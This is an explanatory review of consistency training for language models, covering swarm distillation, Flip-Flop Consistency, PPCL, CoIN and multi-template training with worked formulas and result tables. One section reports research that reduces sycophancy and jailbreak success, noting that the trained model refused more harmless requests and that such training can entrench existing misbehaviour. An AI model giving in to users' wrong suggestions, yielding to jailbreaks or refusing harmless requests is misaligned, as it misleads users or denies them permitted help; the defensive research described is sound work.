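Training with a consistency loss adjusts a model's weights so that the model responds similarly to equivalent phrasings of a prompt. This takes extra compute during training, but afterwards the model processes only the user's phrasing, whereas voting takes extra compute for every answer.

A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants, and training changes the weights to lower it. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Consistency training adds a second penalty, and sometimes uses it alone:

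loss = penalty for wrong answers + λ × difference between the responses to p and p′

The weight λ sets how much the difference counts. The methods vary in how they measure this difference and what they use as the target. The target matters because training can make two responses alike by moving them towards the better one or the worse one.

### Measuring the difference between two responses

In the earlier example of the suspicious email, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 90% under phrasing 1 and 40% under phrasing 2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities, Q, predicts answers drawn from another set, P:

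KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers y of P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero only when the two sets are identical. It is 0.55 with phrasing 1 as P and phrasing 2 as Q, and 0.75 with the roles reversed, so the choice of target affects the result.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss in fine-tuning, equals the KL divergence plus an amount that depends only on the target. If the target is a single correct answer, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer.

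The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats the two sets of probabilities equally. It averages the KL divergence of each set from their midpoint, which here is 65% "Yes" and 35% "No". For the two phrasings this gives 0.15.

Neither the KL nor the JS formula includes the correct answer. If the email isn't spam, raising the probability of "Yes" under phrasing 2 to 90% moves the model away from the correct answer, but it brings both divergences to zero, just as lowering the probability under phrasing 1 to 40% would.

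### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, a different team from the one behind SCoP, introduced swarm distillation to improve classification without labeled data. The method needs only unlabeled inputs and several templates. For each input x, a program picks two templates at random, draws a label ŷ from the model's predictions under template i, and trains the model to give that label under template j:

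loss = − mean over x, i and j of log P(ŷ | x, template j)

Distillation normally trains one model to imitate another. Here a single model learns to match its own predictions across different templates, and each template serves sometimes as the teacher and sometimes as the student. Each training step holds the teacher's prediction fixed and adjusts the student's prediction toward it.

The easiest way for a model to achieve perfect agreement is to give every input the same label, a failure known as collapse. To prevent it, Zhou and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. They also stopped training early, guided by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

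kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model said "yes" 98% of the time, whatever the question, its answers under two templates would match about 96% of the time. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa would be zero. Zhou and colleagues kept the version of the model from just before kappa began a steady decline.

They tested T0, a model fine-tuned on many tasks with written prompts, on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. Swarm distillation raised the 3-billion-parameter version's accuracy with voting on nine of the 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. The table shows results for five of the datasets before and after training.

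| Dataset | Accuracy with voting | Median accuracy of templates | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 64.6 → 75.2% | 64.1 → 73.9% | 0.644 → 0.662 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the end of a passage) | 27.8 → 34.2% | 27.5 → 33.4% | 0.164 → 0.402 |
| ANLI R1 (a harder version of the RTE task) | 34.6 → 38.4% | 33.7 → 35.7% | 0.221 → 0.145 |
| CB (a small dataset of the same kind) | 46.4 → 47.6% | 50.0 → 48.2% | 0.440 → 0.254 |
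| WSC (which noun does a pronoun refer to?) | 69.2 → 58.3% | 64.4 → 59.3% | 0.255 → 0.462 |

Agreement and accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. On WSC, kappa nearly doubled while accuracy with voting fell by almost 11 points. On ANLI R1, accuracy rose while kappa fell by a third. Zhou and colleagues attribute the WSC result to the stopping rule, since a version from earlier in training was more accurate than the original model. That defends the training, but it also means that selecting a version by agreement led to a bad choice.

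Not all of the improvement came from consistency between templates. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained each template on its own predictions instead of another template's. This had almost no effect on RTE, so the gain there seems to come from sharing predictions between templates. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the control raised accuracy with voting from 78.0% to 82.3%, close to swarm distillation's 82.7%.

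Neither measure shows how the worst template's accuracy changed, because one scores the combined answer from voting and the other is the median across templates.

### What the model learns to imitate

A student template in swarm distillation has many teachers, which may contradict each other. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, prove that the student ends up imitating their average. If qᵢ is the prediction under teacher template i, q̄ the average of these predictions, and pⱼ the student's prediction, then

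mean over i of KL(qᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = KL(q̄ ‖ pⱼ) + a constant.

The constant measures how much the teachers differ from each other. The student can't change it, so training can lower the left side only by moving pⱼ towards q̄.

Voting computes this same average for a single-word answer, so a perfectly trained model would answer any phrasing as if it had combined all of them. In the email example, the model would favour "Yes" under all three phrasings. It would then be right under every phrasing if the email is spam, but would go from two right answers out of three to none if it isn't.

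### Swarm distillation on user requests

Cao and colleagues adapted the method to free-standing requests. They took 10,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, and paraphrased them as they had for their benchmark. They then trained the model with LoRA, using its answer to one phrasing as the target for another, and stopped when its confidence in a given answer began to vary more between phrasings. The scores below are win rates on RobustAlpacaEval.

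| Model | Per-query worst | Average | Per-query best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 → 3.89 | 19.52 → 19.31 | 43.54 → 40.27 | 13.32 → 12.72 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 → 5.99 | 23.97 → 22.09 | 52.05 → 47.78 | 16.25 → 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 → 7.99 | 29.18 → 26.44 | 54.86 → 50.15 | 15.61 → 14.83 |

The spread shrank slightly for every model, mostly because the best answers got worse. The per-query worst score changed by −1.53, +1.16 and −1.39 points. With only 100 queries, changes of this size could be chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that the method improves the worst score. The average fell for all three models. For the largest model, it fell proportionally more than the standard deviation, which rose from 53% to 56% of the average.

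If swarm distillation had fully taught the models to answer as a vote would, their worst-case scores should have come much closer to their worst-case scores with voting, which were all above 17%.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the models probably overfitted to their own outputs, which may be noisier or worse than the developers' original training data, but they did not test this. The control from the 2022 study would help test it. If training each phrasing on its own answer lowered the average just as much, the harm would come from self-generated text and not from the pressure to be consistent. Hejabi and colleagues think the average over phrasings was a poor target.

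Sampling noise may also have hidden some success. The loss makes answer probabilities similar across phrasings, but a model that chooses its words at random can still write eleven different answers to eleven phrasings, even when the probabilities are identical.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each phrased several ways. It answers 50 correctly under every phrasing, 20 incorrectly under every phrasing, and 30 correctly under half of the phrasings. Training then makes the model give the same answer to every phrasing of a question and changes nothing else. The result depends on how many of those 30 questions the model now answers correctly.

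| | Average | Per-query worst | Per-query best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Shared answer right on 24 of the 30 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Shared answer right on 6 of the 30 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The loss rewards sameness, so it rates the last two rows as equally good.

In this idealised case the per-query worst score can't fall. If a question gets different answers under different phrasings, it already counts as a failure because at least one answer is wrong, so a wrong shared answer doesn't change its score. A wrong shared answer can lower the average and best scores, however, and the worst-template score can also fall. If each of three templates is right on a different third of the questions, every template scores 33%, but the majority answer could be wrong every time, which would reduce the worst-template score to zero.

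Real training also has side effects because the same weights produce all the answers. Changing them to make the answers to one question consistent can introduce errors on another that the model used to get right under every phrasing. This may explain why the per-query worst scores of two Llama models fell, if the falls were real.

Even the per-query worst score can mislead on its own if a model has collapsed to one answer. A model that answers "yes" to everything would score 50% on this measure in a test where half the correct answers are "yes". The model above had the same score before training, although the collapsed model has learned nothing about the questions.

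### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues tried to improve the target. Their method, Flip-Flop Consistency or F2C, also uses no correct labels in its loss, but it ignores inputs on which the templates are too divided and gives more influence to the confident ones. Training on one input works as follows:

1. The model scores every possible label under every template, and each template votes for its most probable label.
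2. If one label gets more than half of the votes, it becomes the target. If not, the program skips the input and applies no loss.
3. A cross-entropy term trains the model to give the target label under every template.
4. The program ranks the templates that voted for the target by their margin, meaning how far the target's score exceeds that of the next label. The few with the largest margins form a confident group.
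5. A KL term pulls all other templates towards the average prediction of the confident group, and a JS term pulls the confident templates towards each other.

If all the templates already agree by a wide margin, the program leaves out the KL term. Here is an invented example with five templates and a confident group of two.

| Template | "Yes" | "No" | Vote | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | In the confident group |
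| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Yes | In the confident group |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | Unsure, pulled towards the group |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | Unsure, pulled towards the group |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | No | Dissenting, pulled towards the group |

"Yes" has four votes out of five and becomes the target. The confident group's average is 90% "Yes", whereas swarm distillation would have used the average of all five templates, 65%. The KL divergence from the group's average is 0.31 for template 3, 0.41 for template 4 and 1.03 for template 5, so template 5 contributes most to the loss. If "No" is the right answer, the loss most heavily penalizes the only template that gave it. With three possible labels and votes of two, two and one, no label would have a majority and the model would learn nothing from the input.

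Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, separately on each of the 11 datasets from the 2022 study. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The table shows average changes from the original model, in points.

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 over templates |
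|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only (step 3) | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Full F2C | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Nearly all of F2C's improvement comes from training the model on the majority label among its own votes. The terms that compare templates with each other add about half a point of F1 and don't improve agreement. Swarm distillation didn't raise agreement on average in this test.

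### What F2C did to the worst template

Hejabi and colleagues report no worst-template score. They report the standard deviation instead of the best-to-worst gap because the gap is highly sensitive to outliers. That is sensible for comparing methods stably, but worst-case robustness depends on the lowest score even if it is an outlier, because anyone who uses the worst template gets that score.

The published means and standard deviations still bound the worst-template F1. With V templates, it lies between 1/√(V − 1) and √(V − 1) standard deviations below the mean. On five of the 11 datasets, these bounds are tight enough to prove that the worst-template F1 rose.

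| Dataset | Templates | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Worst template before | Worst template after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 35.43 → 70.28 | 2.20 → 2.12 | at most 35 | at least 66 |
| StoryCloze | 5 | 85.35 → 96.32 | 7.78 → 0.46 | at most 82 | at least 95 |
| ANLI R1 | 15 | 39.23 → 58.43 | 13.97 → 2.61 | at most 36 | at least 48 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 54.43 → 64.98 | 3.69 → 2.43 | at most 53 | at least 60 |
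| RTE | 10 | 77.90 → 81.55 | 4.12 → 0.82 | at most 77 | at least 79 |

This is better evidence than the swarm distillation results for user requests, although it concerns templates rather than individual queries. On the other six datasets, worst-case performance could have improved or worsened.

F2C raised agreement but lowered F1 on two tasks where the majority label was unreliable. On WSC, agreement rose from 74.29% to 75.23%, but F1 fell from 42.39 to 41.68. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.00% to 87.01% and F1 fell from 11.45 to 9.99. Hejabi and colleagues had checked the original model's majority labels against the correct ones on a separate set of examples, and found an F1 of 38.71 for WSC and 1.20 for WiC. Almost every WiC example had a majority label, so the rule of skipping inputs without a majority excluded very few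 of them. The model probably answered "no" to nearly every WiC example, in which case its templates agreed because they shared a bias.

On HellaSwag, the trained model did better than its target, reaching an F1 of 70.28 even though the majority labels had an F1 of only 37.83. The model may already have recognised the right endings and learned from training to express them in the form that the scoring required. The scores came from the probabilities of the possible labels, a method that Hua and colleagues found can make a capable model look as if it were guessing. F2C models also did better on datasets that they had not trained on, with F1 rising in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test dataset, by 7.6 points on average. Because the gain transfers so widely, it probably comes from a general habit of answering rather than from anything learned about particular templates.

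Mean F1 and agreement also improved over the original model on templates held out of training, and generally improved further with more training templates. On RTE, Hejabi and colleagues trained with five templates and tested on the other five. On the three ANLI datasets, they held out five templates and trained with five or ten of the rest. Performance on held-out templates matters for worst-case robustness because users will not keep to the wordings that a developer trained on.

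Overall results were similar on Llama-3.2-3B, where agreement rose by 14.21 points and mean F1 by 7.98. On this model F2C also raised F1 on WSC, from 44.74 to 54.58, so the dataset alone does not explain the failure with Qwen.

F2C still uses some labels, though. Hejabi and colleagues chose among versions of each trained model by F1 on labeled validation examples, and picked the method's settings by hand for each dataset. They note that selecting versions by worst-case performance instead could give different trade-offs. Someone without labels would have to select by agreement or some other substitute, and that step is where swarm distillation went wrong on WSC. All of the F2C experiments involve classification with 3-billion-parameter models, and it is not obvious how to take a majority vote over essays or emails.

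### A trusted phrasing as the target

When developers know which version of a prompt works, they can train the model to respond the same way to other versions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this with prompts to which they had added material that should not affect the answer. In one experiment they added a line in which the user favours a wrong answer, and in the other they put a jailbreak around a harmful request. They used the model's own response to the clean prompt as the training target for the altered one. The models gave in to wrong suggestions less often, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

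These scores measure resistance to misleading additions, which is different from performance on the worst of several fluent paraphrases. Irpan and colleagues trained on jailbreaks only where the model had refused the clean request, and they warn that without such a filter a developer could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misbehaviour that a model already has. With ordinary paraphrases, nothing marks which version the model will answer well, and perplexity, hidden states and model preference did not reliably identify it in the tests described earlier.

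### Consistency with correct labels

The surest target is the correct answer, if the developer has it. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used labeled data to train models for voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent, setting an alarm, and mark which words give the time and date. Their method, PPCL, pairs each request with one altered copy and combines three terms:

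loss = λ₁ × cross-entropy on the original + λ₂ × cross-entropy on the copy + λ₃ × JS divergence between the two outputs

The first two terms train the model to give the correct output under both wordings, and the third penalises any remaining difference. The JS term compares the outputs token by token, except for paraphrases, which can lead to outputs of different lengths. For paraphrases, it compares the predictions averaged over the whole output, which is a looser test because averaging discards the order of the tokens.

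The altered copies contained synonyms, paraphrases or sound-alike errors like those a speech recogniser might make. Qiang and colleagues measured the drop in a model's score when the wording changed, as a percentage of its score on the original requests. On the MASSIVE dataset, paraphrasing lowered LLaMA-7b's score by 8.62% on intents and 16.14% on marking words. The next table shows how much of such losses each form of training recovered. Every version also trained on the original requests with their correct labels.

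| Altered wording and task | JS term only | Correct labels on copies only | Both (PPCL) | Correct labels on about ten times as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, intent | 9% | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Paraphrases, marking words | 6% | 45% | 60% | 74% |
| Synonyms, intent | 13% | 60% | 73% | 71% |
| Synonyms, marking words | 19% | 47% | 85% | 53% |

The JS consistency term helped little on its own. Training the model on reworded requests with their correct outputs helped much more, and adding the consistency term improved results further. For paraphrases, PPCL did no better than ordinary training on more reworded copies, so its advantage there was needing less data.

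PPCL's results don't measure worst-case performance, because each test request had only one altered copy of each kind. They compare the average for the original wordings with the average for the altered ones. Qiang and colleagues also made the test copies by the same methods as the training copies, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of rewording.

A consistency loss can also teach a model to ignore a distinction that some users intend, if the paired prompts differ in meaning. The PPCL paper paraphrased "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am", and its automatic filter accepted the two sentences as similar enough. The paper counted it as an error when the model responded to the paraphrase by opening the calendar instead of the alarm clock. After PPCL, the model set an alarm. But reminders and alarms are different things on most phones,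 so the original model's response was arguably right.

### Aligning the model's internal states

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied the pressure for consistency inside the model. Their method, CoIN, takes the hidden state of the last token as a summary of an instruction together with its input and answer. It then compares summaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If h is the summary of an example, h⁺ the summary of the same example with a paraphrased instruction, and h⁻ that of an example with the same instruction but a different input and answer, the contrastive loss is

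loss = − log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + sum over h⁻ of exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

The loss is small when h is much closer to the paraphrase than to the different examples. Yan and colleagues set τ to 0.05, so small differences in similarity change the loss substantially. With one different example, the loss is 0.13 if h has a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the different example, and 0.69 if the two similarities are equal.

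Without the different examples, the loss would only pull paraphrases together, and the model could satisfy it by giving every input the same internal state. Yan and colleagues chose examples that share an instruction because the model already separates different tasks easily. A cross-entropy term keeps training the model to produce the correct answer, but too much weight on the contrastive loss harmed the model's ability to generate text.

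They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of LLaMA, on 25 datasets and tested it on ten. The tasks were familiar from training but the instructions were new. The comparison model had the same training data and the cross-entropy loss alone. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points in accuracy over it. The gain depended on how the instruction differed:

| Instructions | Cross-entropy only | CoIN |
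|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Paraphrased | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| With typing errors | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| With words replaced | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| With a random string added | 65.8% | 68.8% |

The largest gains came on damaged instructions. On fluent ones, the kind that matter here, CoIN gained less than two points.

Yan and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over instructions but not the score of the worst one. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, mean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.4% and the standard deviation fell from 9.2 to 3.9 points. On recognising paraphrases, the mean rose from 63.0% to 68.5% and the standard deviation fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points. Since the mean rose and the spread roughly halved on both tasks, the lowest scores very probably rose too. Both changes were much smaller on sentiment and on inference between sentences. The two tasks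 with large gains are the closest to CoIN's training objective, since the contrastive loss trains the model to do something very similar to recognising paraphrases.

PPCL and CoIN both add a consistency term to training on correct answers for reworded prompts. Their original tests used different models, tasks and measures. Sadrieh and Štefánik later tested both methods under the same conditions against ordinary training on many templates. Sadrieh found that, on Llama models, the similarity PPCL produced did not carry over to new phrasings and tasks.

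## Training on many phrasings, compared with consistency losses

Much of the gain from PPCL, the consistency method for voice assistants, came from ordinary training on reworded requests with their correct outputs, so a developer might do as well without a consistency term. Multi-template training presents each labeled task under several templates and fine-tunes the model in the usual way to give the correct answer under all of them. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared this method with PPCL and with CoIN, which trains a model to have similar internal states for equivalent phrasings.

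### The comparison

Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. They chose base versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that any differences would come from their own training. They updated all the weights of the two smaller models, but in the two models with 8 billion parameters they trained only the LoRA weights they added.

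The training data came from 48 datasets on tasks such as question answering, summarisation and judging the sentiment of reviews, with 4 to 12 templates each. The 11 test datasets had 5 to 15 templates each and covered other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so both the tasks and their wordings were new to the models.

The templates differ in structure as well as vocabulary. In one test question, someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and the model has to choose whether the cause was a couple whispering behind them or a tall person in front. One template asks for the most plausible cause. Another gives the model a sentence to continue, and in a third the user hesitates between the options and asks for help.

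The main measure was Rouge-L, which compares the model's written answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, even with other words in between. In its usual form,

Rouge-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Rouge-L scores depend on whether an answer has the expected form as well as the right content. An exact match scores 1, but the correct answer "Yes, it does follow" scores 0.4 if the reference is "yes".

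For each test dataset, Sadrieh and Štefánik recorded the scores of the best and worst templates and the average over all templates. Their worst-case result is therefore the worst template's score on a whole dataset, and they don't report the lowest score for each query.

### Four ways to fill a batch

During training, a program groups examples into batches, here of 256, and changes the weights once after each batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik filled the batches in four ways:

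- Single template: each dataset keeps one template throughout. This is standard instruction tuning and serves as the baseline.
- All shuffled: the program mixes all examples and templates at random.
- All in one batch: every template of an example goes into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses only one template.

The table compares the first and last of these. Each cell gives the Rouge-L score with a single template, then with one template per batch.

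| Model | Worst template | Average | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.308 → 0.449 | 0.514 → 0.563 | 0.618 → 0.648 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.210 → 0.363 | 0.479 → 0.534 | 0.629 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.416 → 0.462 | 0.634 → 0.653 | 0.753 → 0.760 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.519 → 0.493 | 0.639 → 0.645 | 0.730 → 0.723 |

On the first three models, the worst template's score rose two to three times as much as the average, and the best template's score rose slightly too. This is what users would want, whereas swarm distillation on user requests narrowed the spread mostly by making the best answers worse.

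Longer training explains only part of the gain. Each example appears once per template, so one pass through the multi-template data takes more weight updates than one pass through the single-template data. To measure the effect of the extra updates, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on a single template for five passes. The floor rose to 0.354 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.242 for Llama3.2-1B. These increases were about a third and a fifth, respectively, of the gain from training with one template per batch.

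Llama3.1-8B is the exception. With a single template it already had the highest floor of the four models, which Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest left less room for improvement. They also found that it did most of its learning in the first 1,000 updates. After that, its validation score during one-at-a-time training fluctuated between about 56 and 64 out of 100, with no trend, so a change of 0.026 in the final floor could depend on when training stopped. Several multi-template methods lowered this model's floor by a statistically significant amount, but the significance test resampled the results of finished models, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

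### What remained of the gap

Sadrieh and Štefánik put the remaining best-to-worst gap at 40–57% of performance but don't state the formula. Their published scores nearly reproduce the range if one averages each score over the four models and then calculates

relative gap = (best-template score − worst-template score) / average score.

This gives a relative gap of 56% for single-template training, 47% for PPCL, 45% for all templates shuffled, 43% for CoIN, 42% for one template per batch and 40% for all templates in one batch. The top of the range is therefore the single-template baseline, and training on one template per batch reduced that baseline's relative gap by about a quarter.

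The average hides large differences between models. With one template per batch, the gap was 51% for Llama3.2-1B and 36% for Llama3.1-8B. A gap of 40% is still large for a developer, because two templates for the same task might score 0.70 and 0.46.

The next table gives the worst-template score for every method. PPCL and CoIN need templates that share the same expected answer, so their training set is smaller. The row "shuffled, matching templates" shows the result of ordinary training on that smaller set.

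| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, no training | 0.296 | 0.056 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Single template | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled, matching templates | 0.416 | 0.311 | 0.477 | 0.473 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
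| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

### When templates pull a weight in opposite directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one template per batch as the most reliable way to improve worst-case performance, and attribute its advantage to conflict between gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that the training program uses to decide in which direction and how strongly to adjust each weight to make the correct answers more probable. When a batch contains several templates, the program averages their gradients.

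Suppose a model has only two weights. Template A would change them by +4 and +1, and template B by +2 and −2. The average change is +3 and −0.5. The first weight moves substantially in the direction both templates would move it. On the second, the changes nearly cancel out, and the weight moves slightly in the opposite direction from template A's change. The two templates conflict in sign on one of the two weights (50%), even though their gradients point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51.

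In the Llama models, gradients from at least two templates of the same example had opposite signs on 57% of weights in the 1-billion-parameter model and 64% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The average cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.54, and averaging them cancelled 18–20% of their magnitude. Sign conflicts were most common in the first layers, which process the wording most directly. In the larger model, they affected about 80% of weights in the first layers and 56% in the last layer.

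A conflict on 57–64% of weights is about what one would expect from a handful of templates that broadly agree, because the chance that at least two disagree rises with the number of templates. If gradients were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between templates, the gradients from n templates would all have the same sign on 2/(n + 1) of weights, so four templates would conflict on 60% of weights and five on 67%. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured conflict only between templates of the same example. Different examples in an ordinary batch also pull weights in different directions, and without that comparison it is hard to say how unusual the conflict between templates is.

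In the table, using one template per batch doesn't clearly give a higher floor either. Putting all the templates in one batch, where the conflict should do the most harm, gave a slightly higher floor on three of the four models, and the two methods are practically tied across all four. On the two small models, the best-template scores were lower with all the templates in one batch, by 0.021 and 0.026. The conflict may well lower a model's scores on its best templates, but the results don't show that it lowers the floor.

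In the thesis that extends this study, Sadrieh tried to resolve the conflict within each batch. One method, Prompt-TIES, borrows a technique for merging separately trained models. It discards the smallest entries of each template's gradient, finds the most common sign among the remaining entries for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. If a third template in the example would change the second weight by −1, the ordinary average over the three templates would be −0.67, while Prompt-TIES would leave out template A's entry and use −1.5. Another method, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

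Sadrieh reports that these methods nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Multi-template training, PPCL and CoIN improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance. So a higher worst-template score doesn't guarantee steadier answers to each question. For example, if a model used to answer a question correctly under one template in ten and now does so under five in ten, its average improves and its variance rises, but someone using the worst template still gets a wrong answer.

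### Four worked examples instead of training

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested whether worked examples in the prompt could replace training. They put four solved questions before each test question, all in the same template, and left the base model's weights unchanged. This method had an advantage because the examples came from the test dataset itself, while the trained models never saw those tasks.

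Prompting with four examples was much worse than multi-template training for three of the models. With this method, Llama3.2-1B averaged 0.192 and its lowest score was 0.056. Without examples it averaged 0.051, because the base model mostly failed to answer in the required form. Adding four examples did not fix this.

Qwen3-8B was far stronger from the start. With four examples it averaged 0.660, above the 0.634 of single-template training. Its floor of 0.469 was slightly above the floor for one template per batch and within 0.016 of the best trained version's. For a capable model, a few worked examples may raise the worst template's score about as much as fine-tuning on 48 datasets. Fine-tuning is a one-time cost, whereas the longer prompt adds to the cost of every request.

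Current chat models have had extensive instruction training, so they should have less trouble with answer formats than any of these base models. The Qwen3-8B result is probably the better guide to chat models, though Sadrieh and Štefánik did not test worked examples on an instruction-trained model.

### Whether the consistency losses added anything

CoIN raised the floor above single-template training on all four models, and PPCL did so on three. However, plain training on many templates did at least as well as these losses in most cases. On the two small models, training with one template per batch gave a higher floor than either loss, by 0.047 to 0.081.

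CoIN did best on the two large models. It had the highest average of any trained version of Qwen3-8B, at 0.673 against 0.668 for all shuffled. On Llama3.1-8B, it was the only method whose floor, 0.530, exceeded that of single-template training. Sadrieh and Štefánik call the Qwen3-8B result the only exception, but the Llama3.1-8B result is another, and it matters more for the worst case.

The fairest baseline is ordinary training on the same smaller set of templates. PPCL's floor was within 0.005 of the baseline's on three models and 0.048 lower on Qwen3-0.6B, so the consistency term brought no visible improvement. CoIN's floor was lower than the baseline's on both small models, about equal on Qwen3-8B and 0.057 higher on Llama3.1-8B. A clear gain on one of four models is too little evidence to recommend CoIN, but it is a reason to test the method on larger models.

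Tuning may explain part of the result. Sadrieh and Štefánik chose a learning rate for each model and loss, but they tuned the weight of PPCL's consistency term only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the differences.

### Why the effect of the losses did not carry over

A consistency loss could fail because training never makes the model consistent, or because the consistency disappears on new tasks. To find out which happens, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained with each loss and then measured the quantity it penalises.

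CoIN's effect on internal states was measured as the similarity between states for the same example under different templates, minus the similarity between states for different examples. A higher value means that the model groups phrasings by meaning. At the last word of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the value was 0.74 to 0.79 on new tasks, while no other method exceeded 0.063. CoIN's loss therefore had its intended effect on internal states, and the effect carried over to new tasks.

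But a user's prompt doesn't contain the answer. At the last word of the prompt, CoIN's lead shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On the Llama models, CoIN did worse than the strongest plain method (0.21 against 0.26 on Llama3.2-1B). In the cinema example, once each template ended with the words about a tall person, the model could easily group them by their shared answer without recognising that the questions mean the same thing.

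PPCL had a weaker effect on new tasks than on the training tasks. The table shows the JS divergence between Llama3.2-1B's predictions under different templates at the end of the prompt, where zero means identical predictions.

| Training | Known tasks | New tasks | Worst-template Rouge-L on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.210 |
| One at a time | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.363 |
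| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.316 |

PPCL had the lowest divergence on known tasks and the highest on new ones. The pattern was milder on Llama3.1-8B, where PPCL's lead on known tasks disappeared on new ones. On the Qwen models, PPCL did not have the lowest divergence even on known tasks. Plain multi-template training had already reduced divergence there by a factor of two to five compared with a single template, which left little divergence for the extra loss to reduce.

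On new tasks, single-template training gave the most similar predictions of the three but by far the lowest floor.

### Better answers or better-formed answers

Rouge-L penalises a correct answer in an unexpected form, so some of the improvement might come from the model learning the expected form. Sadrieh and Štefánik also report rank classification accuracy, a form of likelihood scoring in which the model only ranks the possible answers and writes nothing. This can help separate learning the form from getting better at the task. Each cell again compares single-template training with one template per batch.

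| Model | Worst template | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.86 → 42.76% | 47.76 → 47.52% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 40.25 → 41.78% | 48.21 → 50.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.68 → 46.19% | 49.66 → 49.82% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45.78 → 44.91% | 54.46 → 55.20% |

Almost all of the gain in worst-template scores disappears when the models are scored on how they rank the answer options instead of by Rouge-L. Qwen3-0.6B's worst-template score rose by 0.141 under Rouge-L, but its ranking accuracy didn't rise. This suggests that multi-template training mainly taught the small models to answer in the expected form under unfamiliar templates, and did much less to help them recognise the right answer. Answering in the expected form matters mainly to developers whose software reads the output.

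Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L to ranking the answer options for several reasons. Ranking gives the model the possible answers, whereas in normal use it has to write one. The right option also needs to score only slightly above the others to count as correct, so the model's written answers could change a lot between templates while its ranking stays the same. Ranking barely separates the methods, since their averages on Qwen3-8B all lie within 0.3 points of each other. It also can't score training tasks that have no fixed set of answers, such as summarisation.

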